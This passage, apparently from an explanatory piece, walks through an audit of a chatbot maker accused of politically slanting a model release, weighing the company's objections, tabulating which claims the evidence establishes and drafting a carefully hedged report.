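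Fennick objects that the law requires accurate advice about public services, that release 7 corrected an earlier slant against the government, and that political questions make up less than 2% of conversations. The auditors accept that the leaflets were accurate, but the lean also appears in answers about foreign policy and party leaders, which neither the law nor the leaflets cover. They reject the second objection because release 6 showed almost no lean and there is no record of a correction. The third objection is fair, so they add the 2% figure to the report.

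| Claim | Conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The releases differ | Established | The change passed a threshold fixed in advance, and a second team found it too |
| 2. The difference is political | Established | Judges from both parties saw it, and non-political answers didn't change |
| 3. It reaches users | Established, for political questions | Ordinary accounts received similar answers |
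| 4. A particular step introduced it | Established for most of the change | The lean largely disappeared without the public-services data |
| 5a. Fennick chose the data to create the lean | Not established | The records give an innocent reason, and the witnesses disagree |
| 5b. Fennick knew about the lean and didn't disclose it | Established | The February test report and the manager's reply |

The fifth claim needs two rows because Fennick's knowledge of the slant is much better documented than its reason for choosing the data. A careful report would say something like this:

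> Release 7's answers to political questions favored the governing party by 23 percentage points more than release 6's did (95% confidence interval 14 to 32). Users received these answers, although political questions make up less than 2% of conversations. Most of the change came from training data about public services. Fennick knew about the lean a month before release and did not disclose it. The evidence does not establish that Fennick chose the data to create the lean. One employee alleges a political motive, but another disputes that account and no document supports it.

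This evidence does not establish that Fennick rigged its chatbot for the government, but clearing Fennick of bias would mean ignoring most of it. Whether knowingly releasing a slanted model counts as deliberate tuning depends on the law the regulator is applying, and the report should not try to settle it. A single document could change the conclusion on motive. If Fennick's logs showed that it had compared three accurate sets of public-services data and chosen this one because it made the answers friendlier to the government, the auditors would have good grounds to call it covert political tuning.
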